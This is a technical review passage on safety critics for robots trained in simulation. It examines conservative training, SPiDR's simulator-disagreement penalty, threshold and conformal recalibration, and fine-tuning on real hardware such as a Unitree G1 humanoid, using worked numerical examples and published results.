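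Conservative training is better suited to data recorded on the robot itself, which already reflects the real dynamics, so the main danger is an untried action. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning from a fixed dataset. A generative model proposes new and altered actions, a classifier picks out those that are unsafe or unlike the data, and training raises their estimated cost. This targets the penalty more precisely than the π/β rule does, but a dataset from a simulator would still reflect the simulator's physics.

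### Comparison with exact answers

For most robots, nobody knows the true score a critic should give, so *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) compared learned critics on two small simulated problems with known answers.

The double integrator is a particle on a line that has to stay between −1 and 1. It can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1, so at speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. At position 0.5, for example, it can move right at a speed of up to 1 and still stop in time. In the other problem, Dubins' car, a vehicle moves at constant speed and has to steer into a circle.

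Chen and colleagues collected data with random actions and trained three kinds of critic to judge which states were safe under the best possible controller. One used SQRL's ordinary cost equation, and another added the conservative term. The third estimated the robot's smallest future distance to the boundary, much like the humanoid's value function in *λ-Reachability*. They then used AUROC to compare each critic's ranking of states with the exact answer.

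The conservative critic consistently ranked states less accurately than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues tried α values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and the smallest worked best. The distance-based critic had an AUROC close to 1 on both problems, while the ordinary critic did reasonably well on the particle and poorly on the car.

Raising every score by the same amount would not change AUROC, so the conservative term must have raised scores unevenly or disturbed learning in some other way. The derivation suggests how the term could have raised scores unevenly. The best controller always takes one particular action in each state, but the random data rarely contain that action, so its π/β is very large. The penalty therefore raises this action's score the most, even in a safe state, where the score should be 0. Chen and colleagues observed that the critic overestimated risk as intended, and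 they note that the method guarantees an overestimate only on average, not for each action.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The conservative critic used a γ of 0.99 and the ordinary critic used 0.9, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference between them. The distance-based critic also had more information, because the program gave it the distance to the boundary, while the other two learned only from failures. Training and testing used the same dynamics, so the results show how conservative training affects learning but not how it affects transfer.

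### Is caution cheap insurance?

A defender of conservative training could accept all of this and still recommend it. If a fall is as bad as 1,000 unnecessarily blocked actions, blocking is worthwhile whenever an action has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a fall. On that view, an engineer who can't measure the dynamics error should set a low threshold or a large α and accept a slower robot. Gao and colleagues also point out that overestimates spread less during training than underestimates do, because the policy avoids actions that seem risky.

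The argument works when the robot has a safe alternative, such as waiting. It is weaker when every way of doing the task carries some risk. In the example, any threshold below 0.083 would block the gait even if the real robot fell no more often than the simulated one, so the robot would never walk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that when the critic overestimates risk too much, no action passes and execution stops. Their limit of 100 draws keeps the robot moving, but only by letting it execute an action the critic has rejected.

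Too much caution also prevents the robot from collecting the data that would correct the critic. Suppose an action's true score is 0.12 and the critic scores it 0.22. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter blocks the action, so the robot never tries it and the data never show that it was acceptable. The conservative loss can make this worse. If the policy proposes the action half the time but the action makes up only 5% of the data, the penalty with α at 0.1 is 0.1 × (0.5/0.05 − 1) = 0.9. SQRL samples actions near the threshold, and an inflated critic would also shift that sampling toward actions that are already safe.

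It is also unclear whether a conservative loss has any advantage over a lower threshold. Adding 0.1 to every score has the same effect on the filter as lowering the threshold by 0.1, which requires no retraining. Conservative training is worthwhile only if it raises the scores of misjudged actions more than the scores of other actions.

Neither method helps when the critic gives a narrow stop and a comfortable one the same score. In simulation, the braking robot stops safely from 0.4 m and from 4 m, so a cost critic scores both as 0 and no threshold can separate them. A critic that predicts the robot's final distance from the wall would output 0.15 m for the first case and 3.75 m for the second. On the slippery floor the robot needs about 0.255 m more to stop, so a required margin of 0.26 m would rule out the first case and allow the second. The engineer still has to guess the margin. With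 a friction coefficient of 0.1, close to that of ice, it would have to be about 1.8 m.

Chen and colleagues tested such a margin under a mismatch in dynamics, though only in simulation. They calculated safety values from a simple car model that ignores tyre slip, then used them in a much more realistic racing simulator. When the predicted margin became too small, a safety controller braked hard and steered toward the middle of the track. A driver taking random actions completed 0.5% of a lap without the safety controller and more than 80% with it when the required margin was at least 4.2 m.

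The same margin protected a learning driver at first. Early in training, the driver completed nearly 80% of a lap, compared with just over 5% for the same algorithm without protection, but it drove at less than 10 km/h. It then learned to go faster without triggering the safety controller. At higher speeds, hard braking combined with steering made the car lose grip and spin, and the driver completed less of the lap. The margin had covered the model's errors at low speed but not at the speeds the driver later reached. A safety critic that learned in the racing simulator itself needed a margin of only 3 m and recovered the car more smoothly.

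### The missing hardware test

None of the experiments with conservative critics described above used a robot. Wu and colleagues applied their method outside simulation, but on an online advertising platform, where a violation meant missing an advertiser's target return.

The closest hardware result comes from the surgical arm, whose twin critics are a mild form of conservative training. Those critics still missed every recorded collision, but they were trained on the arm itself, so the result is weak evidence about transfer from simulation. *SPiDR* (As et al.) transferred a pessimistic method from simulation to real robots, but it bases its penalty on disagreement between simulations with different physics, so the penalty depends on the dynamics in a way that the π/β rule does not.

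An engineer could test this directly and fairly simply by training two critics on the same simulated data for the same fixed policy, one with α at 0 and one with a positive α, then scoring the same recordings of that policy on a robot with both. For a fair comparison, the engineer would set each critic's threshold so that both raised false alarms in the same share of safe runs, then count the violations each one missed. If the positive α had only raised every score by the same amount, both critics would miss the same number of violations.

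## Can uncertainty estimates or recalibration catch what the simulation missed?

An engineer who distrusts the simulator's physics has two options besides conservative training. Before deployment, they can raise the estimated risk wherever the robot model's predictions are uncertain. After some runs on the robot, they can use the outcomes to remap the critic's scores or move the risk threshold without changing the critic.

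### Critics that agree and are all wrong

Suppose an engineer trains five critics for the braking robot, each from different random weights, in the simulator that overstates the floor's friction. All five give full braking at 0.4 m from the wall a score of 0, so they show no disagreement, although the real robot would crash. Ensemble upper bounds and SEVI's evidential critic both respond to a lack of data, but here the critics have plenty of data, all simulated with the wrong friction.

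Disagreement between predictions reflects whatever differs between them, so an engineer who wants a warning about uncertain physics has to vary the physics. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm whose software generated candidate actions by adding random noise to one original action. The spread of the candidates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise and almost no correlation with safety violations. When the candidates came from the policy's own randomness instead, their spread was somewhat predictive of violations, but less so than a network trained to predict them.

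### How SPiDR penalises disagreement

As and colleagues build their method, SPiDR, on this idea. Ordinary domain randomisation trains a policy in many simulated worlds and averages the costs. SPiDR also charges the policy for actions whose outcome depends on which world it is in. The training program works as follows:

1. It draws a set of simulated worlds with different physical parameters and runs the current policy in each.
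2. At every step, it gives the same state and action to n more randomised simulators, and each produces a next state.
3. It computes the variance of each component of these next states, such as a joint angle or a speed, and adds the variances together to get v(s, a).
4. It replaces the cost c with c + λ · v(s, a), where λ sets the weight of the penalty.
5. It trains the policy with a standard algorithm that keeps the total penalised cost within a limit.

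In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight extra simulators were enough to keep safety costs within the limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

Several algorithms that can perform the last step train a cost critic on the penalised cost. Even a small penalty can matter because the critic adds it up over later steps. In the earlier gait example, with γ at 0.9, the simulated score was 0.083 and the true score was 0.310. An extra cost of 0.025 per step would close that gap. The score would no longer be a probability, and with a larger penalty it could exceed 1.

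For the braking robot, suppose each simulator's μ is drawn uniformly from 0.7 to 0.9. After braking from 2 m/s for one step of 0.05 seconds, the simulated robots are moving at 1.56 to 1.66 m/s. All of them will stop before the wall, so a critic trained in any of these simulators would give a score of 0. SPiDR still adds a penalty because the speeds differ.

But the penalty doesn't depend on the distance to the wall. The simulated speeds differ by the same amount whether the robot brakes from 0.4 m or from 4 m, so both get the same penalty per step. The policy therefore learns to avoid hard braking everywhere, probably by driving more slowly. With a wider friction range of μ = 0.3 to 0.9, about 35% of the simulated robots would hit the wall from 0.4 m and none would from 4 m, so the average cost would distinguish the two cases even without a penalty.

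### What the guarantee assumes

SPiDR's guarantee starts from a limit on a policy's real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) · average D

D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. L is the steepest rate at which the policy's expected cost changes between neighbouring states. As and colleagues prove that if the penalty covers the worst mismatch at every state and action, any policy whose penalised cost is within the limit also has a real cost within the limit. The proof requires L and D to be finite, and the result is useful only if some policy can keep its penalised cost within the limit.

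Nobody can compute D from simulation alone, so SPiDR uses λ · v in its place. A second theorem connects the two. With high probability,

largest D ≤ C₁ · v + C₂ · ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms, apart from slowly growing logarithms in the constants. It does not reduce ε, which limits how far the real dynamics may be from the average of the simulated worlds. An engineer has to choose a λ large enough to cover this mismatch too, but cannot determine from the simulator how large λ must be.

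The theorem measures ε with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real robot can reach a next state that none of the simulators would produce. On the laboratory floor, where μ is 0.4, the braking robot is moving at 1.80 m/s after the first step, outside the simulated range of 1.56 to 1.66 m/s, so the theorem's assumption fails and its guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also requires the simulators' predictions to have some minimum spread. If every simulator used the same friction coefficient and left out the same sensor delay, v could be 0 during braking, and no value of λ would raise the score.

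The penalty can still help outside the simulators' range, though without a guarantee. As and colleagues ran six tests in which a second simulator stood in for reality. In five, they changed physical properties that had stayed fixed during training. In the sixth, a race-car task, they added tyre forces that the training simulators lacked. SPiDR kept costs within the limit in all six tests, and domain randomisation in none. In the race-car task, domain randomisation still exceeded the limit when they widened the range of one throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

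SPiDR probably succeeded because the missing physics mattered most where the simulators already disagreed. In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, v was largest for strong actions and when the pole was almost upright, where small errors grow quickly. Tyres probably also slip most in the fast manoeuvres where the simulated cars disagreed. A robot stepping slowly onto ice would be a harder case, because simulators that contain only dry floors might agree closely about a slow step.

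### SPiDR on a race car and a Unitree Go1

As and colleagues also ran policies trained with SPiDR on the real race car and Unitree Go1, where domain randomisation had exceeded the cost limits. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles, and its cost rose with collision energy. The Go1 had to follow speed and turning commands, with a cost of 1 for every step when a joint came too close to the end of its range.

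Each policy ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the limit on both robots. SPiDR also did better at the car's task than the domain-randomised policy, which often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the competing method RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. However, RAMU had trained in a single simulated world, so the lack of randomisation may have caused its falls.

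These trials are good evidence that a disagreement penalty can keep a policy's real cost within a limit, but they do not test whether a critic's scores are calibrated.

Choosing λ also involved real data. As and colleagues recommend starting on the robot with a large λ and lowering it until the real cost approaches the limit. On the car, they tried penalty weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 was enough. A large enough starting λ makes even the first run safe, but lowering it to its final value is a kind of recalibration on hardware.

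### What a new threshold can and cannot repair

An engineer can use real outcomes to adjust a finished critic without retraining it, either by lowering the threshold or by applying a monotone rescaling, which changes the scores but keeps their order. Suppose a robot should reject any action with a true risk above 0.2, and two critics score the same four actions.

| Action | True risk | Critic A | Critic B |
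|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Walk slowly on a dry floor | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Run on a dry floor | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Walk slowly on a wet floor | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

At a threshold of 0.2, both critics allow all four actions. Critic A's scores are all half the true risk, so doubling them or lowering the threshold to 0.1 makes every decision correct. Critic B's scores don't reflect the danger of the wet floor. To block the wet-floor action, the engineer would have to set the threshold below 0.04, which would also block slow walking on a dry floor and leave the robot standing still. Monotone rescaling can't help either, because the wet-floor action would still score lower than the dry-floor one.

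Even the simple repair needs a fair amount of data. If Critic A scores 50 independent runs at 0.1 and ten of them end in a fall, the best estimate is that its scores should double. But the 95% confidence interval for the fall rate is 10% to 34%, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from 1 to 3.4.

A rescaled critic can also be calibrated and still fail when conditions change. Suppose a third critic gives slow walking the same score on dry floors, where the risk is 0.10, and wet floors, where it is 0.40. If 10% of the floor is wet during calibration, the average risk is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13, so the engineer maps the shared score to 0.13. The critic is then right on average but still allows every wet step. If half the floor is wet the next day, the average risk rises to 0.25 but the score stays at 0.13.

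Feldman and colleagues tested lower thresholds on their simulated quadcopter, using its critic in the style of *Recovery RL*. They ran 500 flights at each of ten thresholds, and the crash rate hardly changed. If the critic had only underestimated risk uniformly, a lower threshold should have prevented more crashes, so its ranking of actions was probably wrong too.

As and colleagues tried something similar on the real race car by lowering the cost limit during training, which is like adding the same safety margin everywhere. The real cost fell but stayed above the intended limit even with a training limit of zero, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the zero limit.

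### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a way to set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed miss rate, however poor the critic is. Suppose an engineer records 19 falls on the robot, notes the critic's score shortly before each, and sets the threshold at the second-lowest score. If the next fall comes from the same process as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The alarm misses the fall only if the score ranks in the lowest two, so the chance of a miss is 2/20, or 10%.

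For N recorded failures and a target miss rate ε, the engineer sets the threshold so that ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ of the recorded scores are at or above it, where the brackets mean rounding up. The lowest miss rate that N failures can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 failures. The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of falls the engineer might have recorded. With one particular set of 19, there is about an 8% chance that the true miss rate is above 20%.

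A poor critic leads to false alarms. If some of the recorded falls happened on the wet floor, where Critic B's score is 0.04, the threshold may have to drop to 0.04. The alarm would then also sound during ordinary walking.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning the recorded failures and the next one were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent falls of one robot under the same policy and conditions meet this condition, but falls in a simulator with the wrong friction are not exchangeable with falls on the robot. A threshold chosen from simulated falls therefore has a guaranteed miss rate only in the simulator.

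Feldman and colleagues apply this method to a warning system based on human judgement. A person watches a robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The system then gives each later state a danger score, which is higher the closer the state is to those where the person stopped a run and the farther it is from safe ones. The researchers prove that the same set of stopping points can both define the score and set the warning threshold, which is useful when failures are scarce.

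### Failures missing from the calibration data

Feldman and colleagues also tested what happens when calibration data omit a kind of failure. Their simulated quadcopter flew in a room with obstacles in both halves, and they calibrated the warning system on 25 failures with a target miss rate of 5%. When 25% or 50% of the calibration flights started in the upper half of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the test flights started there. When no calibration flights started there, the miss rate rose steeply as the share of test flights starting there increased.

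They give a limit on this damage. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failure states,

miss rate ≤ ε + (N/(N + 1)) · (2d − d²)

Suppose a fifth of the robot's failures are of a kind absent from calibration. If the alarm misses all of these and 5% of the rest, it misses 24% of failures overall. The formula gives an upper bound of 40%. An engineer cannot use the formula to predict the miss rate without knowing how common the new failures will be.

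Simulation can leave out a kind of failure, just as those calibration flights did. The quadcopter experiment suggests that about six real examples, a quarter of the 25 failures, can restore the miss rate. But someone has to know that the failure exists and produce it several times.

Acting on a warning also changes which failures remain. When Feldman and colleagues made the simulated quadcopter's controller avoid the region that the warning system marked as unsafe, crashes fell from 52% to 32% of flights. This was still well above what one might expect from the calibrated miss rate, and the remaining crashes clustered near the corners of obstacles. Letting the original controller fly until the alarm sounded, then steering toward a recorded safe flight, reduced crashes to 14%. Until an alarm, the original controller produces the same distribution of states as it did during calibration, so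 the warnings remain valid.

Feldman and colleagues also tested the same method on a real quadcopter. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and marked 52 as unsafe, and the resulting system guided 30 real flights. The danger scores mostly stayed below the threshold but occasionally crossed it, which had not happened in simulation. They attribute this to differences between the simulated and real quadcopters. They did not measure a miss rate on hardware.

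### Adjusting confidence on a real car

A fixed rescaling makes the same correction everywhere, even in conditions where the predictor is much less reliable. Mao and colleagues instead adjust the track predictor's confidence on their small real car, a DonkeyCar, according to how unusual the current situation looks.

The basic tool is temperature scaling, which divides a prediction's log-odds by a number T. When T is above 1, every probability moves toward 0.5. At a T of 3, for example, a predicted risk of 0.05 becomes 0.27, and one of 0.95 becomes 0.73. Mao and colleagues calculate T for each prediction as

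T = T_k · exp(w_ρ · ρ + w_δ · δ)

T_k is a base temperature for predictions k frames ahead. The score ρ is high when a second network, trained on normal driving, reconstructs the recent camera images poorly, and δ is high when the steering commands or the predicted motion look unusual. The researchers fitted the weights w_ρ and w_δ on normal drives and artificially altered data. They also averaged the network's predictions over the original image and eight altered copies.

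They then tested the system on the real car under four disturbances absent from the calibration data. The table shows how well the original network ranked safe and unsafe frames, and then the expected calibration error for its raw predictions, the best competing method, and the new method.

| Disturbance | AUROC of the network | Uncalibrated error | Best competing method | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
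| Darkness | 0.676 | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.165 |
| Blur | 0.774 | 0.221 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Steering and throttle errors | 0.763 | 0.251 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| Processing delays | 0.756 | 0.259 | 0.181 | 0.127 |
| Average | 0.742 | 0.274 | 0.184 | 0.116 |

The average calibration error was 37% lower than with the best competing method. But the network's AUROC had been 0.944 in normal driving, so the disturbances also made its ranking worse. Temperature scaling does little to fix that, because it can move an overconfident prediction closer to 0.5 but not across it.

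Adding δ to ρ did not significantly reduce the average calibration error, even for steering errors and delays. Mao and colleagues explain that a car with faulty steering soon reaches places where the camera images look unusual, so ρ detects the fault indirectly. That may be early enough for a small car on an indoor track, but a legged robot could already be falling by the time its camera images look unusual.

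The DonkeyCar's predictor learned from real drives with one fixed controller, not from a simulator. It scores images rather than proposed actions, so it is not a cost Q-function. The temperature rule could still work with a simulation-trained critic. With a risk threshold of 0.2, a higher T would push low scores up toward the threshold and make the filter more cautious in unfamiliar situations. But ρ and δ describe the situation before the robot acts, so every proposed action would get the same T and their risk ranking would not change. The robot could use the rule to decide when to stop or slow down, but not which action to choose. A higher T also moves scores toward 0.5, which would be an arbitrary target for a discounted critic because a score of 0.5 no longer means an even chance of a violation.

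### Calibrating a simulation-trained predictor on a real arm

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a critic trained in simulation. It uses pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. At each step, a small network called a probe reads the policy's internal activations and estimates the risk that the attempt will fail. An alarm sounds when the risk exceeds a threshold that changes during the attempt.

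They mainly propose adding deliberately altered attempts, with extra objects on the table or reworded instructions, to the data used to train the probe, set the threshold, or both. They tested each choice on a real Franka arm with two policies, π₀ and π₀-FAST. The table reports F1 averaged over nine alarm settings. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

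| Use of altered attempts | F1 with π₀ | F1 with π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Threshold only | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Training only | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Both | 0.541 | 0.805 |
| Always predict failure | 0.732 | 0.765 |

Recalibrating the threshold without changing the probe raised F1 by 0.04 with π₀ and by less than 0.01 with π₀-FAST. Retraining the probe raised it by 0.18 and 0.06, respectively. This fits the idea that a new threshold can't add information that the scores lack. The results are less clear for the area under the curve of detections against false alarms. With π₀, recalibration improved this area from 0.263 to 0.342, while retraining barely changed it.

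To test sim-to-real transfer, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe entirely on simulated attempts by π₀, then set its threshold using altered attempts on the real arm. On real attempts, it reached an F1 of 0.523 and an area under the detection curve of 0.410. A probe trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real data reached 0.478 and 0.228, respectively. Simulated training data were therefore useful on the real arm, at least when real training data were scarce.

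Neither probe performed well in absolute terms. Most of the real attempts failed, so a rule that always predicted failure would have scored an F1 of 0.732 in the main π₀ test. Rajaprakash and colleagues did not test the simulation-trained probe with a threshold set in simulation, so the experiment does not show how much the real calibration data helped. They acknowledge that altered attempts do not restore exchangeability when the robot meets some other change.

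The same conformal procedure could set a threshold for a cost critic. Because the threshold comes from successful attempts, it would limit false alarms rather than missed failures, which are the errors that matter most for falls. Successful runs are much easier to collect on a walking robot than falls, but an engineer who wants a guaranteed miss rate still needs recorded failures, or harmless substitutes for them, from the robot itself.

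## How does fine-tuning on the robot correct the critic?

Fine-tuning continues the critic's original training with transitions recorded on the robot. The critic's equation stays the same, but the next states now come from the real floor, motors and joints instead of the simulator. Fine-tuning can therefore change how the critic ranks actions, which rescaling the scores or moving the threshold does not do.

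### How a correction travels backwards

The braking robot from earlier starts braking at 2 m/s, 0.4 m from the wall, and the critic scores this 0 because the simulated floor had twice the grip of the real one. An engineer pads the wall, lets the robot run into it once and trains the critic on the recording. In each pass, the program replaces every score with its target, which it calculates using a γ of 0.9 and the scores from the previous pass.

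| Distance to wall | Speed | Score from simulation | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 2.00 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 m | 1.80 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.22 m | 1.61 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.14 m | 1.41 m/s | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.08 m | 1.22 m/s | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

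After four passes, every score is correct. The simulated robot could not have stopped from 0.08 m from the wall either, so the critic already scored that state correctly, and the correction starts there rather than at the wall. The critic had not learned that 0.14 m leads to 0.08 m on the real robot. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *MESA* that a change in dynamics leaves the violating states the same but can greatly change the behaviour that leads to them.

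A pretrained critic can therefore learn from a near miss. If a supervisor catches the robot at 0.08 m, the recording still contains the link that was missing, and the first four scores rise as they do in the table. But the program has to leave out the step in which the supervisor grabs the robot. Otherwise it would treat full braking at 0.08 m as safe and lower a correct score.

Near misses don't help correct the critic for a hazard that the simulator omits. In the earlier wet-tile example, the simulated robot never fell while walking, so no state along the way has a high score that could spread backwards, and the correction can only start from real falls.

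A correct score at 0.4 m also comes too late, since no action can save the robot there. The correction has to propagate two steps further back, to 0.6 m, where the robot can still brake in time and the filter can reject continuing to drive. A recording that begins only when the robot brakes would not contain those steps.

### How fast the scores should move

One recording is enough to correct the critic for the braking robot, which crashes every time, but random hazards are harder. In the earlier gait example, the chance of a fall at each step is 1% in simulation and 5% on the robot, so with γ at 0.9 the score should rise from 0.083 to 0.310. Suppose the program uses each real step once and moves the score a tenth of the way toward its target each time. On average, the score then passes a risk threshold of 0.2 after about 50 steps, during which the robot falls two or three times. Afterwards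 the score fluctuates around 0.310 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a stretch without falls can take it back below the threshold. Moving the score only a hundredth of the way each time reduces the standard deviation to 0.025, but reaching the threshold then takes about 500 steps and 25 falls.

Engineers reduce the number of falls needed by storing the transitions and training on each one many times. Two or three falls can then raise the score as much as 25 would without this reuse, although the result depends on whether those few falls were typical.

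The target network also slows the correction. It usually moves half a percent of the way toward the critic with each update, so it lags the critic by roughly 200 updates. A correction passes through the target network once for every step it travels back, so it takes around 2,000 updates to reach states ten steps before a failure. A neural network critic can spread the correction faster because it gives similar scores to similar states, but this may also raise the scores of safe states that resemble dangerous ones.

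### What to do with the simulated data

SQRL freezes its critic after pretraining, while Thananjeyan and colleagues continue to update theirs and keep the pretraining data in the same memory as the new data. Their old and new transitions agree because they come from the same robot or the same simulator, but simulated and real transitions can contradict each other. If the critic is trained on both with a squared error, it learns the risk of a robot whose chance of a fall is a weighted average of the simulated and real robots' chances. For the gait, the scores are as follows.

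| Simulated share of the training data | Learned score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 |
| 75% | 0.153 |
| 50% | 0.213 |
| 25% | 0.265 |
| 0% | 0.310 |

With three quarters of the data simulated, a filter with a threshold of 0.2 still allows the gait, however long the training lasts.

Dropping the simulated data risks making the critic forget what it learned in simulation. A few hours of careful operation may produce thousands of safe transitions and no violations. Every cost in such data is 0, so each target is γ times the next score. If γ is 0.9 and the recorded behaviour matches the policy, each pass over the data reduces the highest score by at least a tenth, and less than a tenth of it is left after 22 passes. Because the network shares its weights between states, the scores of dangerous states that the robot never visited may also fall.

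Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, guard against this by filling a fixed share of every training batch with the earlier data, which include deliberate collisions. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, the share of old data shrinks as the robot gathers experience. Chen and Nan worked entirely in simulation, and both sets of data followed the same physics, so mixing them did not bias the critic in the way the table describes.

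A team moving to a real robot could keep only the simulated transitions close to a violation. For the braking robot, these are the transitions from 0.08 m onwards, where the simulated and real outcomes agree. The team would discard the simulated stops from 0.4 m, which contradict what happens on the real robot. Choosing the cut-off requires some real data, and for a fall that begins with flexing legs, simulation and reality may not agree at any point.

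During fine-tuning, Chen and Nan also compute each target with the action that the filter would execute in the next state, including any correction or recovery action. The critic's score then reflects the robot's risk with the filter running, and real data can show whether the recovery works. They use a separate, slowly changing copy of the critic to decide when the recovery policy takes over, so that the decision does not flip with every update. In one of their simulated tasks, a Franka arm reaching past obstacles, collisions fell from 70% of episodes without the system to none with the full system. This comparison does not show how much the updates contributed.

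### Too few violations

The number of violations limits what the critic can learn about random hazards. Ten falls in 200 steps are consistent with a true fall rate between 2.4% and 9%, so the correct score for the gait could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.45. Han and Feng similarly warn that real trajectories for training are usually few and biased, and that estimates of high costs become inaccurate when the data lack rare cases.

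Sampling the recorded falls more often than they occurred adds no information and distorts the score. If the program picks each fall five times as often as each safe step, a 5% chance of a fall looks like 21%, and the gait's score becomes 0.65 instead of 0.31. This would be harmless for the braking robot, since full braking from 0.4 m always ends in a crash.

An active filter also reduces the number of falls. Those that remain happen mainly where the critic missed the danger, so they provide data on the errors that fine-tuning needs to correct.

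A critic needs fewer violations to learn from if it learns distances instead of yes-or-no costs, because even a safe run shows how close the robot came to an obstacle.

### A humanoid before and after fine-tuning

Li (2026) used such a critic in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a study of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Li trained filters in simulation, fine-tuned them on data from the real robot, and tested them on the robot before and after fine-tuning. A simple controller steers the G1 toward a waypoint by setting its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and a separate walking controller moves the joints. The filter checks only these three velocity commands. When the critic's score is too low, a recovery policy, which Li calls the actor, chooses different commands.

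The critic's target uses the safety margin h, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 m:

target = (1 − γ) · h + γ · min(h, Q(s′, a′))

Here a low score means danger, whereas in a cost critic a high score does. With γ at 0.98, the score is roughly the smallest margin the robot will have if it executes the command and then follows the recovery policy, so it is a distance, not a probability of collision. The 1 m limit makes the score stricter than a collision test, since a robot that passes 0.7 m from an obstacle without touching it has a margin of −0.3 m.

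Li built the simulated laboratory from videos of the real one and placed up to two blue bins in it. Of the three kinds of filter, one used camera images, one used LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), and one used both. Each also had a variant that predicted the next state with a learned model and scored that prediction.

For fine-tuning, a person remotely drove the real G1 along 157 trajectories while the robot recorded its sensor data, its velocity commands and the LiDAR distance to the nearest obstacle. Remote-controlled runs are usable because each target needs only one recorded step, after which the recovery policy supplies the action. Training started from the simulation-trained weights and updated the actor and its two critics together, while the networks that turn images and laser points into features stayed frozen. It used only real data, in 50 rounds of 250 updates with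 512 transitions each, and the robot did not move during training.

At the 200 updates per step estimated above, these 12,500 updates could carry a correction back about 60 steps. At the recordings' 15 steps per second, that is around four seconds, or a metre at the speeds the robot walked in the tests, which is probably far enough to avoid a bin. But the objective has no term that keeps the actor close to the recorded commands, so the actor could still shift towards untried commands whose danger the critic underestimates.

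Li then tested all the filters on the same ten layouts, each with a bin close to the robot's straight path. The table gives the share of runs with a collision and the share of time steps in which the filter changed the command.

| Filter | Collisions, simulation | Collisions, robot before | Collisions, robot after | Active, before | Active, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
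| Camera | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 49% | 43% |
| LiDAR | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% | 39% |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38% | 32% |
| Camera, with prediction | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 47% | 40% |
| LiDAR, with prediction | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47% | 41% |
| Both, with prediction | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40% | 33% |

All six filters collided less often after fine-tuning. If each layout was run once per filter, total collisions fell from 25 in 60 runs to 13 in 60. The evidence for any single filter is weak. The camera filter's drop from eight collisions to five could easily be chance, and three of the other filters improved by only one run each. The fact that all six improved is stronger evidence, although they faced the same ten layouts, so their results are not independent.

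The rise from simulation to the robot is harder to interpret because the tests were different. In simulation, the start and goal were random and a tenth of the scenes had no bin at all, so the robot collided in only 49% of runs without a filter. On the real layouts it collided every time. A fairer comparison is the share of collisions that each filter prevented:

| Filter | Simulation | Robot before | Robot after |
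|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 39% | 20% | 50% |
| LiDAR | 59% | 70% | 90% |
| Both | 63% | 80% | 90% |

By this measure, only the camera filter did worse on the robot than in simulation. The other two did better on the robot even before fine-tuning, perhaps because a single bin straight ahead is easier to avoid than two bins in random places. The raw collision rates can't show that the LiDAR critic became less accurate on the robot.

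The robot had eight collisions with the camera filter and three with the LiDAR filter, which suggests that the camera images caused much of the problem. Both filters steered the same robot with the same kind of velocity commands, so a difference in dynamics should have affected both. Real camera images differ from rendered ones, and the frozen image network turns them into features that the critic and actor had not been trained on in simulation. Fine-tuning may mostly have taught the critic and actor to interpret those features.

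The dynamics also changed. A learned walking policy carried out the velocity commands in simulation, but Unitree's own controller did so on the robot. The real robot averaged 0.20 to 0.24 m/s before fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 to 0.43 m/s in simulation. Shorter paths may explain part of that difference. A slower robot has more time to turn away, so this mismatch could have made the critic too cautious instead of too lenient.

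The results also don't show that the critic's errors caused the collisions. The untuned camera filter changed commands 49% of the time and the robot still hit the bin in eight of ten runs, so failing to intervene can't have been the filter's only fault. In some runs, the critic may have correctly detected danger and the actor then steered badly. After fine-tuning, every filter intervened less often. If fine-tuning had only made the critic classify more situations as dangerous, interventions should have become more frequent, unless better steering took the robot out of danger sooner.

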